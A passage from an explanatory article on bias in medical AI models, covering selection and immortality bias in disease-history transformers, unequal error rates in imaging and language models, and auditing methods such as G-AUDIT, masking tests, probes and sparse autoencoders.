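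Immortality bias is strongest before age 40, and nobody in the Danish test was younger than 50. The predicted death rate may still be too low at 50 or 60, but the AUROC is unaffected by errors that leave the ranking of people unchanged. Even an error that varies with age can preserve the ranking, because the missing deaths lower the predictions most for the youngest people, whose actual risk is lowest.

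The Danish data hid the source effect because the diagnoses came from a national registry of hospital admissions. Hospital records were therefore about equally complete for everyone, and an earlier hospital diagnosis no longer indicated whose records were available. It still indicated who had been ill, so a prediction that was partly an artefact in UK Biobank could rank Danish patients correctly.

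A more revealing test would compare predicted with observed death rates in people under 50, or use a population in which hospital records are missing for some patients. The drop in performance from UK Biobank to the Danish data also looks larger than it should, because most participants in the British test had been in the training data too, though only with their records from before July 2020.

### Synthetic patients

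Delphi-2M can also generate synthetic patient histories. It draws a next event and a waiting time at random from its predicted rates, adds the event to the history and repeats. The researchers generated 400,000 histories this way, each starting from birth with only a randomly assigned sex, and trained a new model on them alone. The new model reached an average AUROC of 0.74 on real held-out participants, only slightly below the original. Such data could let researchers develop models without using private records, to which UK Biobank restricts access. *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease* (2026) describes a version that others trained on 7,144 patients with the published code and that runs in a web browser.

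The synthetic histories very probably carry the same distortions, although this is an inference from how they are made. If the model gives a 30-year-old almost no chance of dying, almost no synthetic patient will die at 30. If a hospital diagnosis raises the predicted rates of other hospital diseases, a synthetic patient who gets one will tend to get more. Because real participants had incomplete records, the data will then contain groups of people who seem sicker than they are.

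The tests in the article would not have found this. The researchers showed that the synthetic histories reproduce the disease rates recorded in UK Biobank and resemble the training data no more closely than held-out participants do. Distorted histories would pass both checks, and the new model's AUROC was also measured on UK Biobank participants. The errors may also be harder to correct afterwards, because a synthetic history contains diagnoses and ages but no enrolment date or data source, so a later user couldn't apply the adjustments that are possible with the original records.

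### Forecasting populations and the 2026 successors

Shmatko and colleagues suggest using models like Delphi-2M to forecast how much disease a region will have over the next ten or twenty years. Van de Wiel also thinks that insurers and health planners would benefit most, because individual uncertainty averages out over large numbers. But he points out that bias does not average out, and planners need the level of risk to be right. A forecast for a city would be too low if it used death rates learned from healthy volunteers and years in which nobody could die. Van de Wiel recommends comparing the predictions with national statistics and correcting them, which planners can do for any outcome that the statistics count reliably.

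In July 2026, Nature published *A Bayesian framework for longitudinal EHR and genetic discovery*, which introduced a successor called ALADYNOULLI. It describes each person as a changing mixture of 21 disease patterns and also uses genetic risk scores. Topol writes in *Sarah Urbut*, an article named after one of the model's developers, that the work covers 348 diseases and 683,000 people from UK Biobank, All of Us and the American hospital group Mass General Brigham. He reports that it predicted more accurately than Delphi-2M. For coronary artery disease within one year, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.68 for a standard American risk calculator.

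That comparison favours the new model, because the calculator was designed for ten-year risk. Over a single year, a model can also score well by recognising patients whose doctors are already investigating the disease. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes a related error in which developers dated diagnoses made after admission to the day of admission, substantially inflating measured performance. The *Aladynoulli Documentation* lists checks for such leakage, including tests that leave a gap of one, three or six months before the prediction period.

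ALADYNOULLI also used inverse probability weighting to reduce selection bias. Weighting can't remove immortality bias, because it can give extra weight only to people who lived long enough to enrol.

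## What the errors mean for individual patients

An error in a predicted risk affects a patient when it changes what a doctor does. Whether it does depends on the patient's level of risk, whether other patients' risks are wrong by the same amount, and whether the training data included similar patients.

### A risk of 12% shown as 6.4%

Suppose a man has a 12% risk of a heart attack in the next ten years, and his doctor offers a preventive drug to anyone with a risk of 10% or more. The doctor estimates risk with a model trained on a cohort in which people who went on to have a heart attack were half as likely to enrol as others with the same inputs. The man's true odds are 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. By the selection formula given earlier, the odds in the cohort are half that, 0.068, so the model predicts a risk of 6.4% and the doctor doesn't offer him the drug. If the drug lowers risk by a quarter,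 three of every 100 men like him will have a heart attack that it would have prevented.

For many other patients, the same error doesn't change the doctor's decision. The model shows a true risk of 4% as 2% and a true risk of 30% as 18%, and the doctor still correctly treats only the second patient. But patients with a true risk between 10% and 18.2% miss treatment they should get, because the model shows their risk as below the 10% cut-off. A doctor who knew about the error could lower the cut-off to 5.3% and would then treat the right people.

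No single cut-off works if the error differs between patients. Suppose the man's neighbour has a true risk of 8%, and people with her inputs were equally likely to enrol whether or not they had the disease. The model estimates her risk at 8% and his at 6.4%. With a cut-off of 7%, only she would be treated, and a clinic with one free place would give it to her.

Patients unlike anyone in the training data have a different problem, because models that fit those data similarly well can give them very different predictions. In an invented cohort of people aged 40 to 60, the risk of a disease is 2% at 40 and 8% at 60. One model adds 0.3 percentage points for each year of age after 40, and another quadruples the risk every 20 years. The two never differ by more than about one point between 40 and 60, but for an 80-year-old the first predicts 14% and the second 32%. The doctor sees only one of these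 numbers, with nothing to mark it as a guess. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* warns of the same problem in radiology, where a program that has to give an answer about an unfamiliar pattern may give a wrong one.

### Brain scans that predict test scores

In *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022) examined which people a set of models got wrong. The models used scans of brain activity to predict how well people would do on cognitive tests, such as vocabulary and reasoning. They were research models, and nobody's care depended on them.

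The researchers scanned 129 people at Yale eight times each, at rest and during tasks. They divided the brain into 268 regions and measured how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. For each of 16 test measures, they excluded people with middling scores and trained a model to tell high scorers from low scorers. The model then classified one person kept out of training. They did this for every person and repeated the procedure 100 times, with a different selection of training participants each time.

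With the most informative scan for each measure, the models did better than chance on 14 of the 16 and were right 68% of the time on average. Greene's group then compared the people the models misclassified with the rest.

| Characteristic | Low scorers often classified as high | High scorers often classified as low |
|---|---|---|
| Education | More | Less |
| Age | Younger | Older |
| Race | White | Other groups |
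| Overall cognitive ability | Higher | Lower |
| Head movement in the scanner | Less | More |

The models had no information about race or education except what the scans contained. They had learned typical profiles of high and low scorers, and they failed for people who did not fit those profiles.

### Why the same people are misclassified

In an invented sample, 80% of the 500 high scorers and 20% of the 500 low scorers went to university. A model that detects only signs of a university education is right about 800 of the 1,000 people. It is wrong about all 100 high scorers who did not go to university and all 100 low scorers who did, however often the researchers retrain it. It will fail for the same kinds of people in another sample with the same link between education and scores.

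At Yale, the models classified most people correctly in nearly every repetition and a smaller group wrongly in nearly every one. This alone is weak evidence that the errors are tied to particular people, because each person's scans stayed the same and the training sets overlapped. Stronger evidence is that, for 15 of the 16 measures, people misclassified from one scan tended to be misclassified from the others too. The models also tended to misclassify the same people on tests of similar abilities.

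The pattern held in two other datasets, one of 163 people from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and one of 664 from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. When Greene and colleagues trained a model on the correctly classified people in one dataset, it did worse than chance on the misclassified people in another. Reversing its predictions made them correct for 64% of those people when the two datasets were Yale and UCLA, and for 76% when they were Yale and the Connectome Project. This is partly a result of how the researchers defined the groups, because if two datasets produce similar models, those models will usually misclassify the same people. But the datasets came from different recruitment efforts, so the similarity of the models still needs explaining. A shared link between test scores and social background is one explanation.

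Recruitment also affected how psychiatric symptoms related to test scores. The Connectome Project chose healthy people, and in its data the two were not linked. Yale and UCLA deliberately recruited people with mental illness, and their participants with more severe illness tended to score lower. A model trained on the Yale or UCLA data could fail for a patient who is ill but scores well.

The models had also learned something about cognition, since brain activity was still related to most test scores after the researchers accounted for the other characteristics. Separating cognition from these characteristics is difficult because standard corrections assume that, for instance, education has the same link to scores in everyone. Greene's group warns that where this is false, a correction can fail or even create a misleading link. Training separate models for the correctly classified and the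 misclassified people raised accuracy, but a clinic couldn't use this directly, because it would need a new patient's true score to choose the right model.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Most research on unequal errors compares demographic groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured the underdiagnosis rate of neural networks trained on three public collections of chest X-rays, with 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. This rate is the share of patients with an abnormal X-ray whom the model labelled "no finding". If a hospital used such a model to decide whom to see first, these patients would wait longer.

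In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, the rate of missed disease was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari's group concluded that the models were wrongly labelling these patients healthy, since noisier data would have raised both kinds of error.

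The NIH collection showed a different pattern, with the highest rates among men and people over 80. The result for the oldest patients is unreliable, because the test set contained only 37 of their images labeled "no finding". The NIH also selects patients whose illnesses it is studying, so its data aren't typical of a hospital.

The labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, and the researchers note that nobody had checked how well it worked for each group. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, consider the experiment insufficient, partly for this reason. The test images came from the same collections as the training images and shared their labelling errors, so a model that had learned to miss disease in one group could show no gap in the test. The measured gaps could be too small, too large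 or due to something else.

### Race in the pixels

Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent unequal errors when a model works with images, because it can infer race from the images themselves. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. According to *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, a review that describes these experiments, the networks could also do this on outside data, and differences in age or tissue density did not explain the result. They could still do it when the researchers degraded the images until experts could no longer recognise them as medical images. According to *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review from August 2026, how the networks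 do this is still unexplained.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound. Networks predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that are more common in some racial groups than others.

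Disease is under-recorded in groups that doctors test less, as described earlier. A network that can identify a patient's group could reproduce this under-recording when it predicts disease, but its ability to identify the group doesn't prove that it does.

### Newer models

Vision-language models learn by matching images to written reports, so they need no separate disease labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one called CheXzero against three radiologists on 666 X-rays. It was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three conditions. But its rate of missed disease differed more between groups, such as women and men or Black and white patients, than the radiologists' rate did. Only about 5% of the images in the full collection come from Black patients,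 so the comparison by race may depend on a few dozen X-rays.

A larger test covered 48 findings in 39,053 images from Spain. The share of cases missed differed between women and men by more than five percentage points for 31 findings, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 findings. Some of these gaps are based on very few patients. For example, the age gap was 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, but only 163 images showed one.

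Three radiologists also tried to guess patients' sex, age and race from 480 X-rays. They did well on sex, poorly on age and barely better than chance on race. A simple classifier using CheXzero's internal state identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. Stating the patient's group in the model's text prompt reduced the gaps between groups for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

Models that analyze tissue slides show similar gaps. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* describes a December 2025 study in which a Harvard Medical School team tested four pathology models on 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed between patient groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models were worse at telling one type of lung cancer from another when the patient was male or African American, and did worse on types of breast cancer when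 the patient was younger.

Unequal numbers of slides explained only part of this, because some gaps remained between groups of comparable size. The team suggests that models become better at diagnosing a cancer in groups where it is common. The models may also rely on the visible effects of a mutation that often accompanies a cancer in one group but is rarer in another. A model that did this would miss patients who have the cancer without the mutation, much as Greene's models failed for people who didn't fit the profile.

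The effect of a patient's group is easier to isolate in general-purpose language models, because researchers can change the stated group and keep the rest of the case the same. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave 286 published cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in eight versions with a different combination of race and sex. With a basic prompt, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons, and in four of them it was lower for Black patients. With a prompt to reason step by step, no difference was significant. Every group had the same cases, so unequal disease rates or image quality can't explain the ten differences.

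### Should developers remove group information?

Supporters of removing race from models argue that it is rarely a cause of disease, and that a model able to recognise it can learn the unequal testing and treatment in the records. Opponents reply that some gaps between groups have other causes. Disease rates do differ, and *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* gives the higher incidence of prostate cancer in Black patients as an example. Image quality can also differ, since breast tissue casts shadows on chest X-rays and body weight affects ultrasound.

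In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people have X-rays that look clear, ambiguous or abnormal. Half of group A is ill, compared with a tenth of group B, but the illness looks the same on X-rays in both groups.

| X-ray | Share of ill people | Share of healthy people | Risk in group A | Risk in group B | Risk if the model can't tell the groups apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20% | 70% | 22% | 3% | 11% |
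| Ambiguous | 30% | 20% | 60% | 14% | 39% |
| Abnormal | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% | 68% |

Doctors order further tests when the risk is 30% or more. Using a model that recognises the groups, they test people in group A whose X-rays are ambiguous or abnormal, and miss 20% of those in the group who are ill. In group B they test only people with abnormal X-rays, and miss 50% of those who are ill. Every risk the model gives is correct, and the gap arises because the doctors apply one cut-off to groups with different disease rates. Group B has more missed cases but fewer false alarms, a combination that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as a sign of bias.

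A model that can't recognise the groups misses 20% of ill patients in both. But it gives a risk of 39% for an ambiguous X-ray, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. In group B, it sends 210 more people for tests, 30 of whom are ill.

If group B really is healthier, removing the information that identifies the group sends many people for tests whose risk is below the level at which doctors had decided to test. If group B is as ill as group A and doctors recorded only a fifth of its cases, a model that recognises the group will deny tests to people who need them. Finding out which is true takes evidence from outside the records, such as the blood tests that revealed unrecorded diabetes and anaemia in UK Biobank.

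Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, ran the largest experiment on removing group information, with 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR. They measured how much of it each model encoded by training a simple classifier on the model's internal state. Models that encoded more tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed disease. For the label "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. This supports the case for removal, although a correlation across models doesn't show that the encoding caused the gaps.

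One of the removal methods trains a second network to identify a patient's group from the first network's internal state, and trains the first network to prevent this. For an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a gap of 20 percentage points in missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. This method and others could close the gap while keeping AUROC about the same, but calibration got worse. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in errors tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups (a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race). When disease rates differ between groups, no realistic model can have both equal error rates and calibrated risks in every group.

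The gains did not reliably carry over to other hospitals either. Yang and Zhang's group compared each model's gap in Boston with its gap elsewhere for 16 combinations of condition and patient characteristic. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the two gaps were only weakly related. A model trained on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from California, labelled ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate in the Californian data. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

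Across 42 combinations of dataset, condition and characteristic, the models that encoded the least group information had smaller gaps in error rates between groups at new hospitals than the models chosen for having the smallest gap where they were developed. The researchers recommend choosing the model that encodes the least group information when no outside data are available. The comparison covered only these gaps, so it doesn't show that the chosen models estimated patients' risk accurately at the new hospitals.

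Other experiments suggest that removing the information does more harm to a model's performance the more the information was helping. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* studied a model that reads pathology reports and identifies where a cancer began. Deleting the features it shared with a model that predicted race changed its accuracy score by at most 1.1 percentage points for White, Black and Asian patients. The two models shared few features, so there was little to delete, and the results for smaller groups were less certain. The Harvard team's method, FAIR-Path, reduced the gaps by about 88% by training pathology models to emphasise differences between cancers and play down differences between groups. *Drop the shortcuts* found that altering images at random during training improved fairness and made race harder to detect.

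*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* argues that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Where a characteristic causes disease, as sex does for breast cancer, Yang and Zhang's group want the model to rely on it as much as the true effect justifies. For race, which may affect disease indirectly through poverty, they leave the choice to those who deploy the model. Their view seems the most defensible, but it requires an estimate of the true effect, which hospital records can't provide if they under-record disease in some groups.

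Developers could instead leave the model unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the number of cut-offs multiplies with each characteristic. Combining their categories of sex, age, race and insurance would require 180 cut-offs, many based on very few patients. Self-reported race can also change with age and circumstances, so the same patient might fall under different cut-offs at different times. Where the groups' ROC curves don't cross, developers could equalize error rates only by deliberately making predictions worse for some patients.

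These remedies apply only where patients' group membership has been recorded. Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025), in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*, note that most studies compare patients by sex or race, sometimes by age, and rarely by anything else. Comparing average accuracy by education would also have missed much of what Greene's group found, because the models failed for some educated and some less educated people, depending on their scores.

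## Detecting encoded bias in the data and inside the model

Comparing error rates can show that a model fails some patients more often than others, but not why. Developers can look for possible causes in the training data before they build a model. Afterward, they can change the model's inputs to see how its predictions respond, or examine the numbers it computes to produce a prediction.

### Scoring attributes before training

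An attribute, such as a patient's age or the type of camera, can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the model can infer it from the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that scores attributes for both conditions. G-AUDIT requires the inputs, the labels and a list of attributes for each patient or image.

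The score for predicting the label is called utility. It is the mutual information between the attribute Z and the label Y,

MI(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the attribute, and H(Y | Z) is what remains afterwards. In the earlier example, 30% of hospital A's patients and 3% of hospital B's had pneumonia. The entropy of the label is 0.65 bits, and knowing the hospital reduces it to 0.54, so the hospital's utility is 0.11 bits. The shadow on the lung, the only real sign of disease in that example, also gives 0.11 bits. (G-AUDIT rescales its scores so that an attribute identical to the label gets 1, and corrects them for chance matches.)

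The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. The researchers train networks to predict the attribute using cross-validation, so each record's prediction, Ẑ, comes from a network that did not train on that record. Detectability is MI(Z; Ẑ).

The disease itself can distort this score. If skin cancer is more common in older people, a network could guess a patient's age by recognising the cancer. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks on malignant and benign images. It doesn't do this when the inputs influence the label, as in predicting death from a patient's condition. In that case, looking only at patients who died would create collider bias, which could make data about a patient's disease seem to reveal unrelated attributes.

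### Skin images and clinical notes

Drenkow's group audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, for the task of separating malignant from benign conditions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
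| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The attributes that scored highest on both measures describe the photograph and are probably proxies for the camera or clinic. The researchers had resized and cropped all images to the same dimensions before the audit, but a network could still recover each image's original height. An audit limited to sex and skin colour would have found almost nothing.

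To estimate how much an attribute with a utility of 0.05 could lower a model's performance, the group added an artificial marker to the images, adjusted how often it matched the label to give it a chosen utility, and trained a model. They tested the model on images where the marker always indicated the wrong label. When the marker's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUROC was about 0.2 lower on these images than on images where the marker kept its usual link to the label. This is a pessimistic estimate for any single attribute, since a marker is easier to detect than which camera took an image, and the link would not reverse completely in a real clinic. But the method assesses attributes one at a time, and a model could combine several.

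The second dataset contained 5,201 short passages from clinical notes at Johns Hopkins, for models that detect stigmatising language, such as wording that casts doubt on what a patient reports. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that recognises the specialty could treat groups differently even if race and sex were hidden from it, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

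In a third audit, of 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature was easy to detect because the data recorded it as a negative number.

G-AUDIT has two main limitations. It can't score an attribute that nobody recorded, and the researchers excluded every skin image with a missing attribute. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a real cause. Age has some utility in the skin data, but older people do have more skin cancer, so a clinician has to judge which high scores are a problem.

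### Comparing how hard each group is to learn

AEquity, a method from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, instead compares patient groups. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) start with a small sample, less than 10% of the data, that contains equal numbers from two groups. They pass it through an existing model and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs data, on the model's internal state. They record the reconstruction error at different sample sizes and use the shape of the resulting curve to estimate how much data each group needs. The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 means that one group needs twice as much data as the other.

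The first use of AEquity is to choose a label. The group re-examined the programme that selected patients by predicted health care costs, where Black patients above the cut-off were sicker than White ones. Among patients at high risk of high total costs, the scores of Black and White patients differed by 0.47, which corresponds to about 1.4 times as much data. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison therefore supported the label that the original researchers had preferred, and it used only 1,024 patients. But AEquity compares the groups with each other, so it would not detect a label that was equally wrong for both.

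The second use is to decide whose data to collect. If the two groups combined are no harder to learn than the larger group alone, the rule is to add equal numbers from both. If combining them makes learning harder, the rule is to add more from the group that is harder to learn. Following this rule reduced the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients by 29 to 96.5% for nine findings on chest X-rays.

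| Finding | Before, White / Black | After, White / Black |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.69 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.61 |

The gap narrowed in all three cases, but only the first is a clear improvement. For pneumonia, it narrowed because the model got worse for White patients, and for consolidation, the model got worse for both groups. A developer who looked only at the gap would miss these declines.

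A test on predicting deaths in an American health survey raises another doubt. The score was 7.0 for White participants, 6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for both combined. Gulamali and colleagues describe the combined score as higher than either group's, but it equals the White participants' score. They then collected more data from Black participants, although their published rule favours the group with the higher score. The gap in AUROC shrank, but the example doesn't show that the score led to the right choice.

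### Hiding the relevant anatomy

A direct test of an image model is to cover the part of the image a doctor would need. If the model still does well, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this for five conditions with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images showing only the lungs. The masks followed either the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

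Even with the whole rectangle hidden in training and testing, the AUROC for pneumonia was at least 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so the area outside the rectangle contains more clues than those three facts. Networks trained on full images also did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. Some of that difference may arise because mostly black images are unlike anything in their training data.

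Disease can still be visible in an image after the lungs are masked. If the mask follows the exact outline of the lungs, the heart stays visible, as can fluid that has collected just beyond the edge. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the images. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images with the lungs masked, and one of those was an enlarged heart. The networks were probably relying on features that doctors don't use, although a network might also detect real signs of disease too faint for a person to see.

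Sourget and colleagues ran the same test on 1,345 photographs of the retina from three types of camera, and the result seemed reassuring. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They compare the size of the disc with that of the cup, the hollow at its center.

| What the network saw in training and testing | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
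| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

The networks needed the disc, as they should. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the photographs of eyes with glaucoma, the AUROC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. It had learned to treat a larger disc as a sign of glaucoma, although disc size alone is not one. Disc size varies between populations, so this shortcut could cause more errors in groups that are rare in the training data. A masking test can show that a model uses the right part of an image, but the model may still rely on the wrong property of that part.

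### Adding one finding to a real X-ray

Researchers can also add a disease to an image and check which predictions change. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combined a generator of synthetic chest X-rays with a publicly available image-editing program. The user supplies a real X-ray and a short text such as "right upper lobe mass", and the program returns the same chest with that finding. Radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic. The researchers kept six findings, each of which appeared in 89 to 99% of the images where it was requested. They dropped emphysema and small lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70% of images.

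They then copied X-rays with no findings, added one finding to each copy, and ran four existing models on the originals and the copies. For each prediction, they measured how far the added finding moved the image up the model's ranking of patients. If a model detects each disease separately, adding a lung mass should raise only its prediction for a mass.

All four models also raised their predictions for other diseases. ElixrB moved images up by 58 to 75 percentile points for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs. Ark+ did this least, but a lung mass still raised its other predictions by 20 to 58 points. The models may have learned that a patient with one visible disease is likely to have others, as was true of patients in the hospitals that supplied their training data. As with the hip-fracture model, a doctor could then count the same evidence twice.

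Some of these changes may be correct, because the editing program sometimes added more than the requested finding. The heart looked enlarged in 92% of the images that were supposed to show only fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50% of those edited to show other findings. But the researchers report the median change, which would barely move for a perfect detector if fewer than half of the images contained the extra finding. The unrequested heart enlargement can therefore explain why predictions of an enlarged heart rose after fluid was added, but probably not most of the other changes. Diseases can also be linked in reality. For example, pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer.

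Cooke's group then trained a model on both real X-rays and edited copies. On the Spanish X-rays, it had a higher AUROC for five of the six findings than a model trained on the same real images alone. But adding the edited copies also made the model tend to underestimate a disease when another was present, because each copy was supposed to contain only one disease.

### Probing the internal state

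An image network turns each image into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and its last layer combines these into a prediction. To find out what information the list contains, researchers freeze the network and replace its last layer with a probe, a new layer trained to predict something else, such as the patient's sex. If the probe does better than chance, the network encodes that information. Yang and colleagues used probes in their experiment on removing group information, and recovered demographic information from networks trained on eye photographs and skin images as well as X-rays.

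Probes can also recover information about where an image came from. Drenkow and colleagues trained a network to recognise malignant skin conditions and then probed it. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98 for the year of the image, 0.95 for its original height and 0.77 for the patient's sex. A positive result doesn't show that the medical training put the information there, since the tissue slide network trained only on everyday photographs also encoded the institution.

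A negative result may mean only that the probe was too weak. ShortKit-ML, the software that searches for shortcuts, runs probes alongside many other detectors and counts how many flag a possible shortcut. It looks for information about the attribute that remains after accounting for the label. Cajas and colleagues first tested 12 of its detectors on artificial internal states in which they controlled the difference between two groups.

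| Difference between the groups, in standard deviations | Detectors that raised a flag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 12 |
| 0.2 | 5 of 12 |
| 0.5 | 7–8 of 12 |
| 0.8 or more | 8 of 12 |

Three detectors raised a flag every time the true difference was zero, so their flags alone are not evidence of bias. Requiring at least seven flags eliminated the false alarms, but it would also miss the difference of 0.2.

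On real chest X-rays, six to eight of the 13 available detectors flagged sex bias in each of the seven networks tested on a Californian collection, and five or six did so in each of the four tested on X-rays from Boston. Without the three unreliable detectors, the counts fell to three to five out of ten for the Californian collection and two or three out of ten for Boston. The detectors agreed even less on age and race. The framework's own cut-off of seven detectors would have missed most of these results.

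Cajas and colleagues also report that the probes detected sex but missed race, which other detectors flagged. They conclude that networks encode race in a less direct form, and that an audit based on simple probes could wrongly clear a model. That is plausible, but their evidence is thin. Of the five detectors that flagged most often on X-rays, three are the unreliable ones. A fourth always raised false alarms when the internal state had 512 numbers, and at least one of the tested networks has 768. The evidence therefore rests mainly on the fifth, which looks for clusters of patients. Their samples were also small, with at most 2,000 images, and in the Boston data they had to combine all non-White patients into one group. In the test described earlier, a simple probe did recover race from CheXzero.

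### A feature for diagnoses dated 1 July

A probe can find only what a researcher thinks of looking for. *TRAIL-UKB* uses a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need a list of attributes. The model under study is a transformer similar to Delphi-2M, trained on 5.1 million first diagnoses from 502,383 UK Biobank participants. At each diagnosis, each of its two layers produces an internal state **h** of 256 numbers. The autoencoder rewrites this state as a sum of components called features,

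**h** ≈ **b** + Σ zᵢ **d**ᵢ,

where **b** is a constant, **d**ᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature *i*, and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. Each layer has 4,096 possible features, but a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero, and on average only 15 to 21 are active at once. The sums reproduce more than 99.7% of the variation in the internal states. When the researchers put these approximations back into the model, its top prediction stayed the same at over 98% of positions.

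The features have no names, so the researchers examined which diagnoses activated each one and compared their context with what is usual for those diagnoses. Without this comparison, a feature that responds to appendicitis would seem to respond to youth as well, because appendicitis patients tend to be young. For one feature, 98.6% of the total activation came from self-reported diagnoses, with a strong concentration on 1 July, a date that a research team may enter when a patient remembers only the year.

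To test what activated a feature, the researchers edited the records and ran the model again without retraining it. They removed the suspected cue for diagnoses where the feature was active and added it for others.

| What the feature seemed to mark | Cue removed | Still active | Cue added | Became active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported diagnoses dated 1 July | Moved to 15 June | 0% | Moved to 1 July | 90.6% |
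| Appendicitis at a young age | Age changed to 60 | 0% | Age changed to 20 | 96.1% |
| Asthma in spring | Moved to February | 74.2% | Moved to April | 80.5% |

The first feature clearly depends on the date. The model receives the date of each diagnosis but not its source, so it can't distinguish a diagnosis actually made on 1 July from one whose date was estimated. The asthma feature stayed active for most diagnoses after their dates were moved to February, so "spring asthma" is an incomplete description of it.

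Which features an autoencoder finds depends partly on chance. The researchers trained the autoencoder three times on the same model, and only 53% of the well-supported features had a counterpart in at least one other run. The 1 July feature appeared in all three runs.

They also added some features' directions to the model's internal state to test whether those features affect its predictions. Adding the asthma, reflux and appendicitis features raised the predicted scores for those diseases, including at points in the record where the actual diagnosis was different. They did not test the 1 July feature this way, so their results show that the model encodes the date pattern but not that the pattern changes any prediction.

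In a further experiment, recording patterns did influence a prediction. The researchers built a classifier from the model's internal states to identify people with treatment-resistant depression, defined by repeated changes of antidepressant in general practice records. The classifier can be written exactly as a weighted sum of features. Its most influential inputs included features for anxiety and back pain, but also one for diagnoses recorded mainly in general practice and one for diagnoses dated between 1997 and 2005. The classifier was weak, with an AUROC of 0.64, and the general practice feature appeared in only one of the three autoencoder runs.

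### Why encoded does not mean used

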